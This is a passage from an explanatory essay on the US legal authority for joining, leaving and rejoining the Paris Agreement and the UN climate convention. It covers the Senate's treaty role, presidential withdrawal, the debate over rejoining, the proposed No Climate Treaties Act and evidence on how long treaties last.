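Negotiators chose the words with equal care. The law professor David Wirth once handled international environmental issues in the State Department's legal office. His 2016 paper, *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise*, says the text deliberately alternates between "shall", which creates a legal duty, and "should", which does not. Governments had also understood since 2009 that they could not call the new agreement a "protocol", because Kyoto had made the word toxic in Washington.

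The final draft of Article 4 still said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide targets for reducing emissions, while developing countries "should" increase their efforts. The American delegation held up the end of the conference until "shall" was changed to "should". The secretariat read out the change as a correction, and the conference adopted the agreement. Under the original wording, the United States would still have chosen its own number, but it would have had a legal duty to take on a target for cutting its total emissions, which is very close to what the committee had described in 1992.

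### Three sources of authority

John Kerry, by then secretary of state, signed the agreement on 22 April 2016, and Obama accepted it that September. Since neither the Senate nor Congress as a whole had approved it, Obama needed another source of authority. Bodansky had suggested three, which a president could combine.

One was the president's own constitutional power to communicate with foreign governments. Submitting a target and reporting on progress are forms of communication. Wirth cited a 1980 agreement with Canada on acid rain as evidence that a president can arrange such exchanges without an explicit statute or treaty.

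Existing statutes offered some support too. In the Global Climate Protection Act of 1987, Congress found that climate change would require "vigorous efforts to achieve international cooperation". The Supreme Court had held that the Clean Air Act covers carbon dioxide, and section 115 of that act deals with American pollution that endangers people in other countries. But neither act expressly authorised the president to join a climate agreement.

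The remaining source of authority was the UNFCCC, which already required the United States to report its emissions and policies and let the parties review each country's progress. If the Paris Agreement only elaborated these duties, the Senate's 1992 consent to the UNFCCC arguably covered it, much as its consent to the Montreal Protocol covers later adjustments. This is probably the best authority for the duties on reporting and review. It is harder to rely on for anything involving targets, because the committee's understanding in 1992 was that targets would return to the Senate.

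Presidents had joined environmental agreements without a Senate vote before Paris. Obama joined the Minamata Convention on Mercury this way in 2013, and Bodansky found no reaction to this in Congress. Earlier presidents had done the same with an air quality agreement with Canada and several regional protocols on air pollution. In each case, American law already required what the agreement required. American law did not already require the 2025 emission target, so these precedents help Obama's case only because the target was not binding.

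Lawyers who accept that Obama acted legally still disagree about what kind of agreement he made. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, class it as a sole executive agreement. Bodansky and Spiro (2016), in *Executive Agreements Plus*, argued that the usual categories leave out agreements like this one, which fit with laws Congress has passed even though Congress has neither approved nor authorised them. In their view, the president's authority comes partly from Congress's implied support.

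Wirth preferred to examine the agreement's duties one by one. He argued that each rests on at least one of the three traditional sources, and some on all three. Five years later, in *Executive Agreements Relying on Implied Statutory Authority* (2021), he replied to Bodansky and Spiro that their claims about Obama's practice could be tested against earlier practice and court decisions. He also feared that their tone would inflame an already heated dispute.

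The classification could affect who may end the agreement. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* that Congress should have as large a part in leaving an agreement as it had in joining it. On this view, a president could end a true sole executive agreement alone. Koh thinks leaving Paris would require Congress's involvement, because the agreement touches on Congress's power to regulate commerce, but Trump has left it twice without asking Congress.

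### The critics' case and the reply

Republican senators objected before the conference began. In October 2015 one introduced a resolution stating that the Senate would consider any agreement reached in Paris a treaty requiring its consent, according to LegiList's *SRES 290* (2015). In November Mike Lee of Utah introduced a resolution for both houses to pass, declaring that the president must submit to the Senate any agreement containing targets and timetables, "whether deemed legally binding or not". It also urged Congress to refuse money for the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries, until he did so. Obama had pledged $3 billion to the fund.

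Lee and his allies argued that the Senate had approved the UNFCCC in 1992 on the understanding that later agreements with targets or timetables would come back to it (Siegel 2015, *Republicans Introduce Resolutions Declaring Obama's Paris Climate Deal Should Need Senate Approval*). John Barrasso of Wyoming called the plan for Paris "a calculated end-run around Congress" (ExchangeMonitor, *Climate Envoy*).

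Other critics worried about the precedent. In *The Paris Agreement and the Imperial Presidency*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded to a lawyer who had concluded that a treaty is whatever a president submits to the Senate as one. The institute argued that this view would let a president enrol the country in any pact by deeming it "not a treaty". Testimony published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned other governments not to count on the United States to honour promises that a president had made alone.

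Some critics accepted that presidents may make executive agreements. One, in an essay on the Tenth Amendment Center's blog, thought the Constitution's original meaning allows them, as well as nonbinding agreements. But he feared that presidents could use them to evade the Senate, and he considered the Paris Agreement "of dubious constitutionality".

Defenders answered that a promise only to announce a goal commits a country to very little. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, pointed out that the United States might already have met such a duty in March 2015, when the White House published its target. The Center for American Progress (2015), a think tank close to the Democrats, stressed that executive agreements are common. But Congress authorised most of them in advance, and it had not done so for climate.

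Lee could point out that the 1992 sentence about adopting targets and timetables doesn't specify binding ones. Defenders could reply that it concerns targets the parties adopt together, whereas in Paris the parties adopted a procedure and each country chose its own target. They could also cite the Copenhagen Accord. On Lee's reading, Obama should have asked for the Senate's consent in 2010 before pledging a 17 percent cut by 2020, yet the Congressional Research Service had concluded that the accord did not involve the treaty power. The defenders probably have the better legal argument, because the Paris Agreement creates so few new duties.

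The critics have a stronger argument when they say that an agreement of this importance should have gone to the Senate. The State Department's list of factors for choosing a legal form includes past practice, the preference of Congress and how far an agreement affects the nation as a whole. The United States had generally joined significant environmental agreements as Article II treaties. But the State Department's factors guide the president's choice without restricting it.

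No court has ruled on the question, and perhaps none could, because someone who sues must show a personal injury and the Paris Agreement imposes nothing directly on companies or individuals. Members of Congress have also struggled to establish standing to sue over a loss of their powers. In 1953, however, a federal appeals court refused to give effect to an executive agreement with Canada on potato imports because the agreement bypassed a procedure Congress had set by law. Congress had passed no law against joining a climate agreement, and neither of the 2015 resolutions got out of committee.

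### Designing for the Senate, or going to both houses

Luke Kemp, then a researcher at the Australian National University, argued in *A climate treaty without the US Congress* (Kemp, 2015) that other governments should design the agreement to let a US president join alone. Kemp wrote that the United States was in a "ratification straitjacket", with a Senate very unlikely to approve an environmental treaty in the foreseeable future.

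Kemp considered two designs. The simpler one combined binding rules on reporting with targets that each country sets for itself, which was close to what governments adopted a few weeks later. He expected it to be weak. He cited estimates that countries' existing pledges were consistent with warming of 4 °C or even 6 °C, and he doubted that international reviews would push governments to do much more.

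He preferred a more elaborate plan that he called "critical mass governance". A central agreement would cover institutions and reporting. Separate protocols would cover subjects such as forests, technology and carbon markets, and countries could opt out of any of them. Members would decide by majority vote, so the United States could not block a protocol it had not joined. The president would accept the protocols within his powers, and other countries would go ahead with the rest. The United States would make up for the missing emission limits by signing binding agreements with other large emitters, such as the European Union, under section 115 of the Clean Air Act.

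Section 115 applies only when the other country gives the United States essentially the same rights over pollution. Canada had to amend its clean air law in 1980 to meet this test for acid rain. Meeting it with every major emitter would have taken years, and Congress could have retaliated by cutting the EPA's budget, as Kemp acknowledged. He was also too pessimistic about the Kigali Amendment, suggesting that a president could accept limits on HFCs without the Senate. Joe Biden sent the amendment to the Senate, which approved it with 69 votes.

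The main objection to Kemp's approach is that every country gets a weaker agreement for the sake of one member that may not stay. Kemp soon took up this problem in *US-proofing the Paris Climate Agreement*, warning that a future president or a hostile Congress could easily reverse a president's acceptance and asking what other countries could do about it. After Trump's election in 2016, he argued in *Better out than in* that the agreement would be better off without the United States.

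Others proposed keeping Congress involved but avoiding the two-thirds rule. In 2008 Nigel Purvis, a former US climate negotiator, suggested handling climate agreements like trade agreements. Congress would pass a law setting goals for the negotiators, and both houses would then approve the result by simple majorities. Bodansky saw little doubt that this would be constitutional, because Congress can regulate emissions under its power over commerce. The same bill could approve the agreement, change domestic law and provide the money. The lower threshold can determine whether an agreement passes. NAFTA passed the Senate 61–38 in 1993, five votes short of the two-thirds a treaty would have needed.

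By 2015, though, Republicans controlled both houses, and Bodansky and Kemp both thought a climate agreement was as sure to fail in a vote of both houses as in a vote of the Senate alone. A congressional-executive agreement would still have needed the House's approval and 60 senators to end debate, and Democrats had been unable to find 60 for an emissions cap in 2010.

### What the route cost

The most important omission from the text is a duty to meet the emission targets. The European Union was willing to accept one, but the United States insisted that the targets not be binding, and as a result no country's target is. The Senate may not have been the only obstacle, since China and other developing countries had refused binding limits in Kyoto and might well have refused them again.

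Wirth thinks the American negotiators gave up more than they had to. Wirth (2015) argued before the conference that a president might accept binding emission limits without a new vote, if existing law gave him enough power to meet them. After the conference, he observed that US emissions in 2014 were 9 percent below the 2005 level, and that the Clean Air Act was quite plausibly enough to reach the 2025 target. Bodansky was more doubtful, because US law contained no national cap and perhaps no authority to create one. Bodansky's caution seems justified. By the time Wirth defended the agreement in August 2016, the Supreme Court had suspended Obama's main rule for power plants. A binding target would have depended partly on that rule, and would have given Lee and Barrasso a much stronger case.

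A nonbinding target is also easy to drop. Wirth noted that Trump, if elected, could abandon the target without leaving the agreement, just by saying, "The United States changed its mind."

Leaving altogether takes little more than a letter to the depositary and a wait. The right to leave had even helped to justify Obama's decision to join alone: Bodansky reasoned that a president who can be reversed has not tied a successor's hands. In October 2016, shortly before the agreement took effect, he published a legal note with the title *Could a Future President Reverse U.S. Approval of the Paris Agreement?*

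A Senate vote would not have made it legally harder to leave the Paris Agreement, because presidents also withdraw from Article II treaties on their own. Bodansky nonetheless expected approval by the Senate or Congress to make withdrawal less likely in practice, because it would suggest broader political support. The Senate had consented to the UNFCCC, and that consent kept the United States in it through Trump's first term but not his second.

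## Leaving and rejoining: Paris twice and the 1992 climate convention

Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the country remained a party for almost three and a half more years. Under the exit clause, which the United Nations quotes in its notice of the second withdrawal, he had to wait until three years after the agreement took effect to give notice, and then another year to leave.

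The Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, so Trump could not give notice of withdrawal before 4 November 2019. His administration gave notice that month, and the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election, which Trump lost. Joe Biden sent the depositary a new acceptance on his first day in office. It took effect after 30 days, so the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement.

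Biden's return to the Paris Agreement started a new three-year period in which the United States could not give notice of withdrawal. That period ended in February 2024, eleven months before Trump came back to office, so this time he could give notice within days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2016 | The Paris Agreement takes effect, with the United States as a party |
| June 2017 | Trump announces that the country will leave |
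| November 2019 | The administration gives notice |
| 4 November 2020 | The United States leaves Paris |
| 20 January 2021 | Biden deposits a new acceptance |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States is a party again |
| 27 January 2025 | Trump's second administration gives notice |
| 7 January 2026 | Trump orders withdrawal from the UNFCCC |
| 27 January 2026 | The United States leaves Paris for the second time |
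| 27 February 2026 | The administration gives notice under the UNFCCC |
| 27 February 2027 | The United States is due to leave the UNFCCC |

The two waiting periods add up to four years, the length of a presidential term, so the date of joining matters a good deal. The agreement took effect less than three months before Barack Obama left office, and the exit clause kept the United States in it for nearly all of Trump's first term. Biden rejoined on his first day in office, but the three-year bar expired while he was still president, so it gave the agreement no protection against his successor.

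### Leaving the parent treaty

Trump's first administration stayed in the UNFCCC and took part in its meetings. In February 2025, at the start of his second term, he ordered a review of every international organisation and agreement the United States belonged to. On 7 January 2026 he signed a memorandum directing withdrawal from the UNFCCC and 65 other bodies.

The memorandum left some doubt about whether he had ordered the United States to leave the UNFCCC. For UN bodies, it defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities" as far as the law allowed, and a government can stop attending and paying without leaving a treaty. Sue Biniaz, a former State Department lawyer who helped design the Paris Agreement, and Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed this out in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal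 from the U.N. Framework*. The formal notice of 27 February removed the doubt. The UNFCCC's three-year bar on withdrawal had expired in the 1990s, so only the one-year notice period remained.

The United States had already stopped acting like a member. In 2025 it did not submit its mandatory emissions report and sent no delegation to the annual conference. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026), it also stopped paying its share of the secretariat's core budget, usually about 22 percent, which Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover. From February 2027 it can attend only as a non-voting observer. No other country has left the convention.

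Leaving the UNFCCC could matter more for a later president than for this one, because only parties to the UNFCCC can belong to the Paris Agreement. Biden needed one document and 30 days to rejoin Paris, but the next president who wants to return will first have to rejoin the UNFCCC, a treaty that the Senate approved.

Leaving may also complicate some of the administration's lawsuits. In May 2025 the Justice Department sued Vermont and New York over laws that require companies responsible for large past emissions to help pay for adapting to climate change. The department argued, among other things, that Vermont's law interfered with American participation in the UNFCCC. Westrate argues in *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* that the government's decision to stop participating fatally undermines that argument. She may be too confident, since the department could reply that leaving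 a treaty is also a foreign policy decision that states should not interfere with.

### May a president leave alone?

The Constitution has no rule on leaving treaties, and practice has changed. In 1798 Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the country. For most of the nineteenth century, Congress or occasionally the Senate authorised or instructed presidents to give notice. In 1899, however, William McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own. A government memorandum of 1909 still called joint action with Congress the more "effective and unquestionable" method. But presidents acted alone more often from Franklin Roosevelt's time onwards, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that this became the norm during the twentieth century.

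The Supreme Court came closest to ruling on the question in *Goldwater v. Carter*. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would recognise the government in Beijing and would end the defence treaty with Taiwan on 1 January 1980. Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. The appeals court reversed, holding that he had acted within his authority. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in December 1979 without hearing oral argument.

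The justices gave several different reasons:

- Warren Burger, William Rehnquist, Potter Stewart and John Paul Stevens thought the case raised a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress.
- Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a body had not confronted the president.
- Thurgood Marshall agreed to dismiss the case but did not explain why.
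- William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because ending the treaty followed from recognising Beijing, and the president alone decides which governments to recognise.
- Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted to hear full argument.

So no justice endorsed a general presidential power to leave treaties. The Court also set aside the appeals court's judgment, the only one in which an American court had accepted such a power.

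When George W. Bush withdrew the United States from a missile defence treaty with Russia, Representative Dennis Kucinich and other members of Congress sued him. In *Kucinich v. Bush* (2002), a district judge dismissed the case, partly because he considered treaty termination a political question.

Most scholars now accept that presidents may withdraw from a treaty on their own, within limits. The American Law Institute adopted this view in its Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential 2018 summary of the law. According to the Restatement, a president may withdraw if international law permits it and neither the Senate's resolution consenting to the treaty nor an act of Congress prohibits it. The Restatement bases this power on established practice and does not treat it as exclusive, so Congress could restrict it.

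The Justice Department went further during Trump's first term. In October 2018 its lawyers concluded that he could leave NAFTA without new legislation, noting that Congress had "imposed no limits on his authority to withdraw", as Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA* reported. That left open whether Congress could impose such limits. The department addressed the question in *Congressionally Mandated Waiting Period for Submitting a Notice of Withdrawal*, a September 2020 opinion on the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to make observation flights over one another's territory. Congress had required 120 days' warning before a withdrawal, and the department called that requirement an unconstitutional intrusion on an exclusive presidential power. The executive branch appears never to have claimed so much before. Such opinions guide government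 lawyers but do not bind the courts or Congress.

### Koh's mirror principle

Harold Koh, the former State Department legal adviser, rejects the idea that presidents have a general power to leave international agreements unilaterally. Under the "mirror principle" he defends in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, leaving the UNFCCC would require a vote by two-thirds of the Senate or by both houses, because the Senate had to approve joining it.

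Koh argues that the Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", along with statutes, and that a president cannot repeal a statute alone. He also thinks the practice since 1979 proves little, because Congress did not care about most of the treaties that presidents ended and no law required presidents to report the terminations. Foreign courts have ruled similarly. Britain's Supreme Court required Parliament's approval before the government could give notice of leaving the European Union, and a South African court stopped the government from leaving the International Criminal Court without a parliamentary vote.

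Defenders of presidential power often compare treaties with appointments. The Senate must confirm a cabinet secretary, but the president can fire one without the Senate's consent. Koh replies that dismissing a subordinate is mostly an internal matter for the executive branch, while a treaty is law that the president has a duty to carry out.

The law professors Sean Murphy and Edward Swaine, one of whom helped write the Restatement, also doubt the appointments comparison, but they disagree with Koh's main conclusion. In Just Security's *Presidential Power to Exit Treaties*, they count about two dozen unilateral withdrawals since *Goldwater*, none of which Congress formally opposed. The Senate has also approved many treaties with exit clauses without requiring another vote before a president uses them. They note that the rules for making and undoing treaties already differ, since Congress can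 override a treaty in domestic law with a later statute passed by ordinary majorities, even though the treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate.

They also worry that a mirror rule would give presidents another reason not to seek approval from Congress, since approval would make an agreement harder to leave. Koh expects the opposite, because other governments would offer more to a president whose promises were harder to break. Both effects seem plausible, but a president weighing whether to ask the Senate usually worries more about finding 67 votes than about how a successor might withdraw.

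For the UNFCCC, Trump probably has the better case under existing law. The Senate approved the exit clause without conditions in 1992, and Congress has passed no law since then restricting its use. Koh is right that silence about obscure treaties is weak evidence of consent, but the UNFCCC was well known, and Congress took no action against the exit when the president openly announced it in 2026.

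### Why the courts have not settled it

Standing is as much an obstacle to challenging a withdrawal as it was to challenging Obama's decision to join Paris. Members of Congress have trouble showing a personal injury because a president who bypasses Congress injures the institution rather than any one member. Congress as a whole might succeed, but it would first have to vote to oppose the president.

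A state might have a better chance. In 2007 the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue the EPA over rising seas that threatened its coast, and Koh argued in 2018 that states and landowners could use similar reasoning to challenge the first exit from Paris. That argument is harder to make for the UNFCCC because the treaty does not require any specific cut in emissions, which helped it through the Senate in 1992. Galbraith told E&E News that the withdrawal does real harm, but that it would be difficult to tie the harm to a particular place and show how a court could remedy it.

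The political question doctrine may be less of an obstacle than it was in 1979. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court held that judges could decide whether Congress had intruded on the president's power to recognise foreign states, and described the doctrine as a narrow exception. Koh infers that a court could now decide a treaty case. But *Zivotofsky* involved a statute that the president refused to follow, and no statute restricts withdrawal from the UNFCCC. The law professor Curtis Bradley expects courts either to call the 2026 withdrawal a political question or to rule for Trump.

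The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, called the exit illegal in the title of its *Trump Illegally Quits World's Bedrock Climate Treaty*. Jean Su, its energy justice director, said that the Senate would have to approve the withdrawal and that the group was considering a lawsuit, according to Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*. No suit over the withdrawal seems to have followed.

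Supporters of the treaty may have good reasons not to sue. Michael Gerrard of Columbia University observed that if courts call leaving a political question, they might say the same about rejoining, which would leave a future president free to return. If a court instead decided the merits, it could rule for Trump and also cast doubt on the Senate's 1992 consent. Even if an American court ruled against Trump after February 2027, the United States might still be outside the treaty, because other governments ordinarily accept a notice of withdrawal without asking whether it complied with the sender's domestic law.

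### Does the Senate's consent survive?

In *Rejoining Treaties* (2020), Galbraith made the fullest case that a president can rejoin a treaty without a new Senate vote, an idea Biniaz had suggested in 2017. She argued that the Senate's original resolution remains in effect after a president withdraws, unless the resolution itself rules this out, two-thirds of the Senate later changes it, or Congress passes a conflicting law. The treaty's rules must also allow the country to return. The UNFCCC's rules do, and in January 2026 the head of its secretariat said that "the doors remain open".

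She relies partly on the fact that Senate resolutions usually set no expiry date and do not limit the president to a single ratification. The 1992 resolution has no such limit. Presidents have also ratified treaties long after the Senate voted. The Senate approved the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations in 1965, for example, and Richard Nixon ratified it in 1972.

Presidents have rejoined international organisations by relying on earlier approvals. Gerald Ford's administration began the US withdrawal from the International Labour Organization in 1975, and Carter rejoined in 1980 without going back to Congress. Ronald Reagan withdrew from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and George W. Bush rejoined it, apparently relying on a statute from the 1940s. But Congress had authorised both memberships by ordinary law, and Galbraith knows of no case in which the United States left an Article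 II treaty and then rejoined it.

Stephen Rademaker set out the main objections in *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?* (2021), published in January 2021, when the treaty's supporters hoped that Biden would rejoin it under the Senate's original consent. He argued that the Senate's consent authorises a president to ratify a treaty once, and that nobody in the Senate had ever understood it to authorise more. If old consents remained valid, he said, a president could revive the defence treaty with Taiwan, which the Senate approved in 1955, and commit the country to fight China without asking any current senator. He also pointed out that the Senate confirms officials in nearly the same words, and suggested that on Galbraith's reasoning a president could reappoint Donald Rumsfeld as defence secretary without a new vote.

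Galbraith (2021) answered Rademaker a few weeks later in *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty*. She thought a return to the Taiwan treaty was highly unlikely in practice, and possible in theory only if no later law had overridden the Senate's consent. She added that appointments are different because the Constitution requires the president to nominate an official before the Senate consents, so a new nomination needs a new vote. She also argued that Rademaker's rule would give presidents more power overall, since one president could cancel dozens of Senate votes by withdrawing from treaties and no successor could restore them alone.

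Rademaker's argument is stronger on what senators thought they were approving, and the age of the 1992 vote makes his objection more serious. Nixon relied on a consent that was seven years old, while a president who relied on the UNFCCC resolution in January 2029 would be using one more than 36 years old. Still, a new president could probably rejoin under either of the main theories of withdrawal. If Koh is right, Trump had no authority to leave and did not cancel the Senate's consent. If Trump did have that authority, Galbraith's argument applies. An opponent of rejoining would have to argue both that a president acting alone can leave and that leaving cancels the Senate's consent.

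Biden never tested the theory. In May 2021 the State Department announced that it would not seek to rejoin Open Skies, citing Russia's failure to return to compliance, as Common Dreams (2021) reported. Some experts still doubt the theory. Arms Control Wonk (2020) called a fresh two-thirds vote the standard requirement, and Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, told Carbon Brief that the Senate's role means there is now "no way back" into the climate treaties.

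A president could also ask Congress to approve the return by ordinary law. With the Senate elected in November 2026, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on such a bill, compared with 11 to approve a treaty. But senators tend to protect their special role in approving treaties. In 1997 the House passed a bill to approve a change to a European arms treaty, but the Senate ignored the bill and approved the change as a treaty. Alternatively, the president could treat the UNFCCC as an executive agreement. Galbraith expects that relabelling a former treaty would meet resistance in Congress and raise concern within the State Department.

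### The earliest return

Returning is simple under international law. A country becomes a party to the UNFCCC 90 days after it deposits its instrument with the UN, and to the Paris Agreement 30 days after it deposits a separate one. Nevitt and Patel calculate that a new president could complete both steps within 120 days of taking office. If the president sends the first document on inauguration day and the second as soon as the UNFCCC takes effect, the dates are as follows:

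| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2029 | The new president takes office and deposits the UNFCCC instrument |
| 20 April 2029 | The United States rejoins the UNFCCC and deposits the Paris instrument |
| 20 May 2029 | The United States rejoins Paris |
| 20 April and 20 May 2032 | The three-year bars on giving notice expire |
| 20 January 2033 | The next presidential term begins |

On this schedule the United States would have been outside the UNFCCC for just over two years and outside Paris for about three years and four months. But a president who opposed the agreements and took office in January 2033 could give notice of withdrawal the same day, and the country would be out of both in January 2034. A president who rejoined only at the end of the term could keep the country in for most of the successor's term, as Obama did, but would lose almost four years of membership by waiting.

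The Paris Agreement may also change while the United States is outside it. Obama could accept the agreement without Congress because American negotiators had kept out duties that he lacked the authority to accept alone. Westrate warns that without American negotiators, the remaining members could adopt terms that a future president could not accept without Congress.

### The Senate's response in 2026

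When Trump ordered the withdrawal, Mitch McConnell and Chuck Grassley were the only senators still serving from the Senate that approved the UNFCCC in 1992. Grassley was inclined to support the president. Once McConnell retires in January 2027, Grassley will be the only one left.

Other Republicans were noncommittal. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana told Davidson that he needed to study the implications, because companies in his state wanted to show European customers how low-carbon their products were. Thom Tillis of North Carolina was still reviewing the list of 66 bodies. Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the environment committee, insisted that the withdrawal needed the Senate's approval.

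Three weeks later, on 28 January, John Barrasso of Wyoming and 23 other Republicans, including Cassidy, introduced the No Climate Treaties Act, timed to coincide with the exit from Paris. Republicans meant the bill to stop a future Democratic president from rejoining, according to *GOP bill would require Senate approval for climate deals* (DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026). In *Barrasso Introduces the No Climate Treaties Act*, Barrasso complained that Democratic administrations had repeatedly bypassed the Senate to join "costly international climate treaties".

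The U.S. Senate's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) has two working sections. One would require the president to submit to the Senate, as a treaty, any agreement on "entry or reentry" into an international climate agreement, explicitly including Paris. The other would prohibit federal spending to carry out or comply with a climate agreement that the Senate has not approved.

If the bill became law, a president would need two-thirds of the Senate to rejoin Paris. It would probably also block Galbraith's route back into the UNFCCC, since she accepts that a later statute can override an old consent. The spending ban is less clearly a threat to the UNFCCC, because the Senate approved that treaty. The bill doesn't define "international climate agreement", so presidents and Congress could argue about whether the term covers, for example, a joint research programme.

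A president might also claim that Congress cannot dictate the legal form of an agreement. The Justice Department's 2020 opinion would offer some support because it treats diplomacy as an exclusive presidential power. However, that opinion concerned leaving treaties rather than joining them. The spending ban would be harder to evade because Congress controls the budget.

Five of the sponsors had voted for the Kigali Amendment in 2022: Cassidy, John Boozman, Shelley Moore Capito, John Kennedy and Roger Wicker. Their support for the bill is consistent with that vote, because Biden had submitted Kigali as a treaty. But their support is a bad sign for any president who hopes to rejoin Paris with their help. All but Cassidy will be in the next Senate, where they will be four of the eight remaining Republicans who voted for Kigali.

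No Democrat had joined the bill by April 2026, according to AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026). It went to the Foreign Relations Committee on the day Barrasso introduced it, and CongressDocket's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) showed no further action by June. Unless it passes first, it will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Republicans can reintroduce it in the next Congress, and Trump could sign it any time before he leaves office. But Republicans will then hold 44 Senate seats, so they would need 16 members of the Democratic caucus to end debate.

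## What makes a commitment outlast a president

The Montreal Protocol has bound the United States under seven presidents. The Paris Agreement bound it under Barack Obama and Joe Biden, and under Donald Trump only until the exit clause allowed him to withdraw. Senate consent alone does not explain the difference. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol and never voted on Paris, but it also approved the UNFCCC, which Trump is leaving too. The Montreal Protocol had two other advantages. Congress wrote its limits into a statute, and the companies that had to comply came to want those limits kept.

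### Do treaties last longer than executive agreements?

The main statistical evidence that Senate consent makes agreements last comes from legal scholar Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019). Nyarko used survival analysis to estimate how long agreements lasted, based on 7,966 that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He counted an agreement as ended in the year it dropped out of *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of agreements in force.

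The method estimates how likely a surviving agreement is to end in each year of its life, then multiplies the yearly chances of survival together, so small differences add up over time. If 2 percent of the surviving agreements ended each year, about 67 percent would be left after twenty years, compared with about 44 percent if 4 percent ended each year.

Nyarko found that treaties last significantly longer than executive agreements, even after he accounted for the president, the subject, the partner country and whether one party controlled the whole government. His summary of the article charts survival probabilities but doesn't give the difference in years. *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, Swaine's 2019 reply to the article, mentions in passing a treaty staying on the books "for a few more years".

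But nobody sends agreements to the Senate at random. If presidents and senators choose the treaty form for agreements they already expect to matter for decades, those agreements will outlast the others even if the Senate's vote changes nothing. Swaine suggests that people tend to push for a Senate vote on agreements with large benefits or costs, and that a longer life may be a by-product. Nyarko's controls remove part of this problem, but not the part that depends on what governments expected from each agreement. He also warned against treating his result as proof of cause and effect.

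Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argued that Nyarko had left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant an agreement to last. For instance, the United States made four successive agreements to sell surplus farm goods to Taiwan, changing the total value of the exports each time. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as the end of a commitment, although the cooperation continued. Koremenos's random sample of 234 agreements from around the world included 76 with the United States, and among these, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end date.

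*Treaties in Force* also doesn't record why an agreement ended. New START, the nuclear treaty that the Senate approved in 2010, expired in February 2026 on the last date its text allowed, and a list of this kind treats that expiry the same as a withdrawal. Swaine also points out the opposite error, that an agreement the United States ignores or violates can stay on the list for years.

A treaty's long life may be a poor sign of commitment. Koremenos notes that a vague treaty can last indefinitely because it requires so little, and thinks this is true of many human rights treaties. The 1962 coffee agreement, which set export quotas for a limited period, arguably required more of the United States than the permanent convention against racial discrimination. The UNFCCC also fits her description. It set no binding emission limits, and for more than thirty years no president had much reason to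 leave it.

Some of the difference may come from how Congress approves executive agreements. Cohen's *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko* (2019) points to a finding in Nyarko's article that agreements both houses approve after negotiation may last about as long as treaties. The agreements that expire sooner are mostly those that presidents make under an existing law. A vote on the finished text might therefore matter more than the two-thirds threshold, though selection could also explain this pattern.

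### Three arms treaties

Presidents have withdrawn from three important arms control treaties without asking the Senate that approved them.

Presidents have withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, passed the Senate 88–2. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 because he wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Senators approved it 93–5 in May 1988, about ten weeks after their unanimous vote on the Montreal Protocol. Donald Trump left it in 2019, five years after the Obama administration first publicly accused Russia of violating it. In 2020 he left the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, which the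 Senate had approved in 1993.

The treaties required only six months' notice of withdrawal. Trump gave notice under the Open Skies Treaty in May 2020, and the withdrawal took effect that November, after he had lost the election but before Biden took office. The Paris Agreement's longer waiting periods had kept the United States in that agreement for nearly his whole term.

The ABM Treaty was in force for almost 30 years and the INF Treaty for 31, which is consistent with Nyarko's finding. But once a president wanted to leave, the old Senate vote did not protect them. Later senators may disagree with those who voted for a treaty. In 1999 the Senate voted 97–3 for a bill that made it national policy to deploy a missile defence system as soon as the technology allowed. That was hard to reconcile with the ABM Treaty, so Bush had reason to think that Congress would accept his decision to withdraw.

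Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty without the 120 days' warning that Congress had required. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members criticised him and drafted a statement that he had broken the law, but Congress never passed it and took no other formal action.

The treaties limited armed forces rather than private industry. No large group of American companies depended on them to sell its products, and some defence contractors could expect new orders when the limits ended. Congress had also not written the limits into domestic law, so none remained in force after the president withdrew from the treaties.

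When Jimmy Carter withdrew from the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress kept part of the commitment in law. It passed the Taiwan Relations Act in April 1979, nine months before the treaty ended. The act did not repeat the promise to defend the island, but it provided for continued arms sales. It is still in force more than 45 years after the end of the treaty, which lasted 25 years.

### Statutes and regulations

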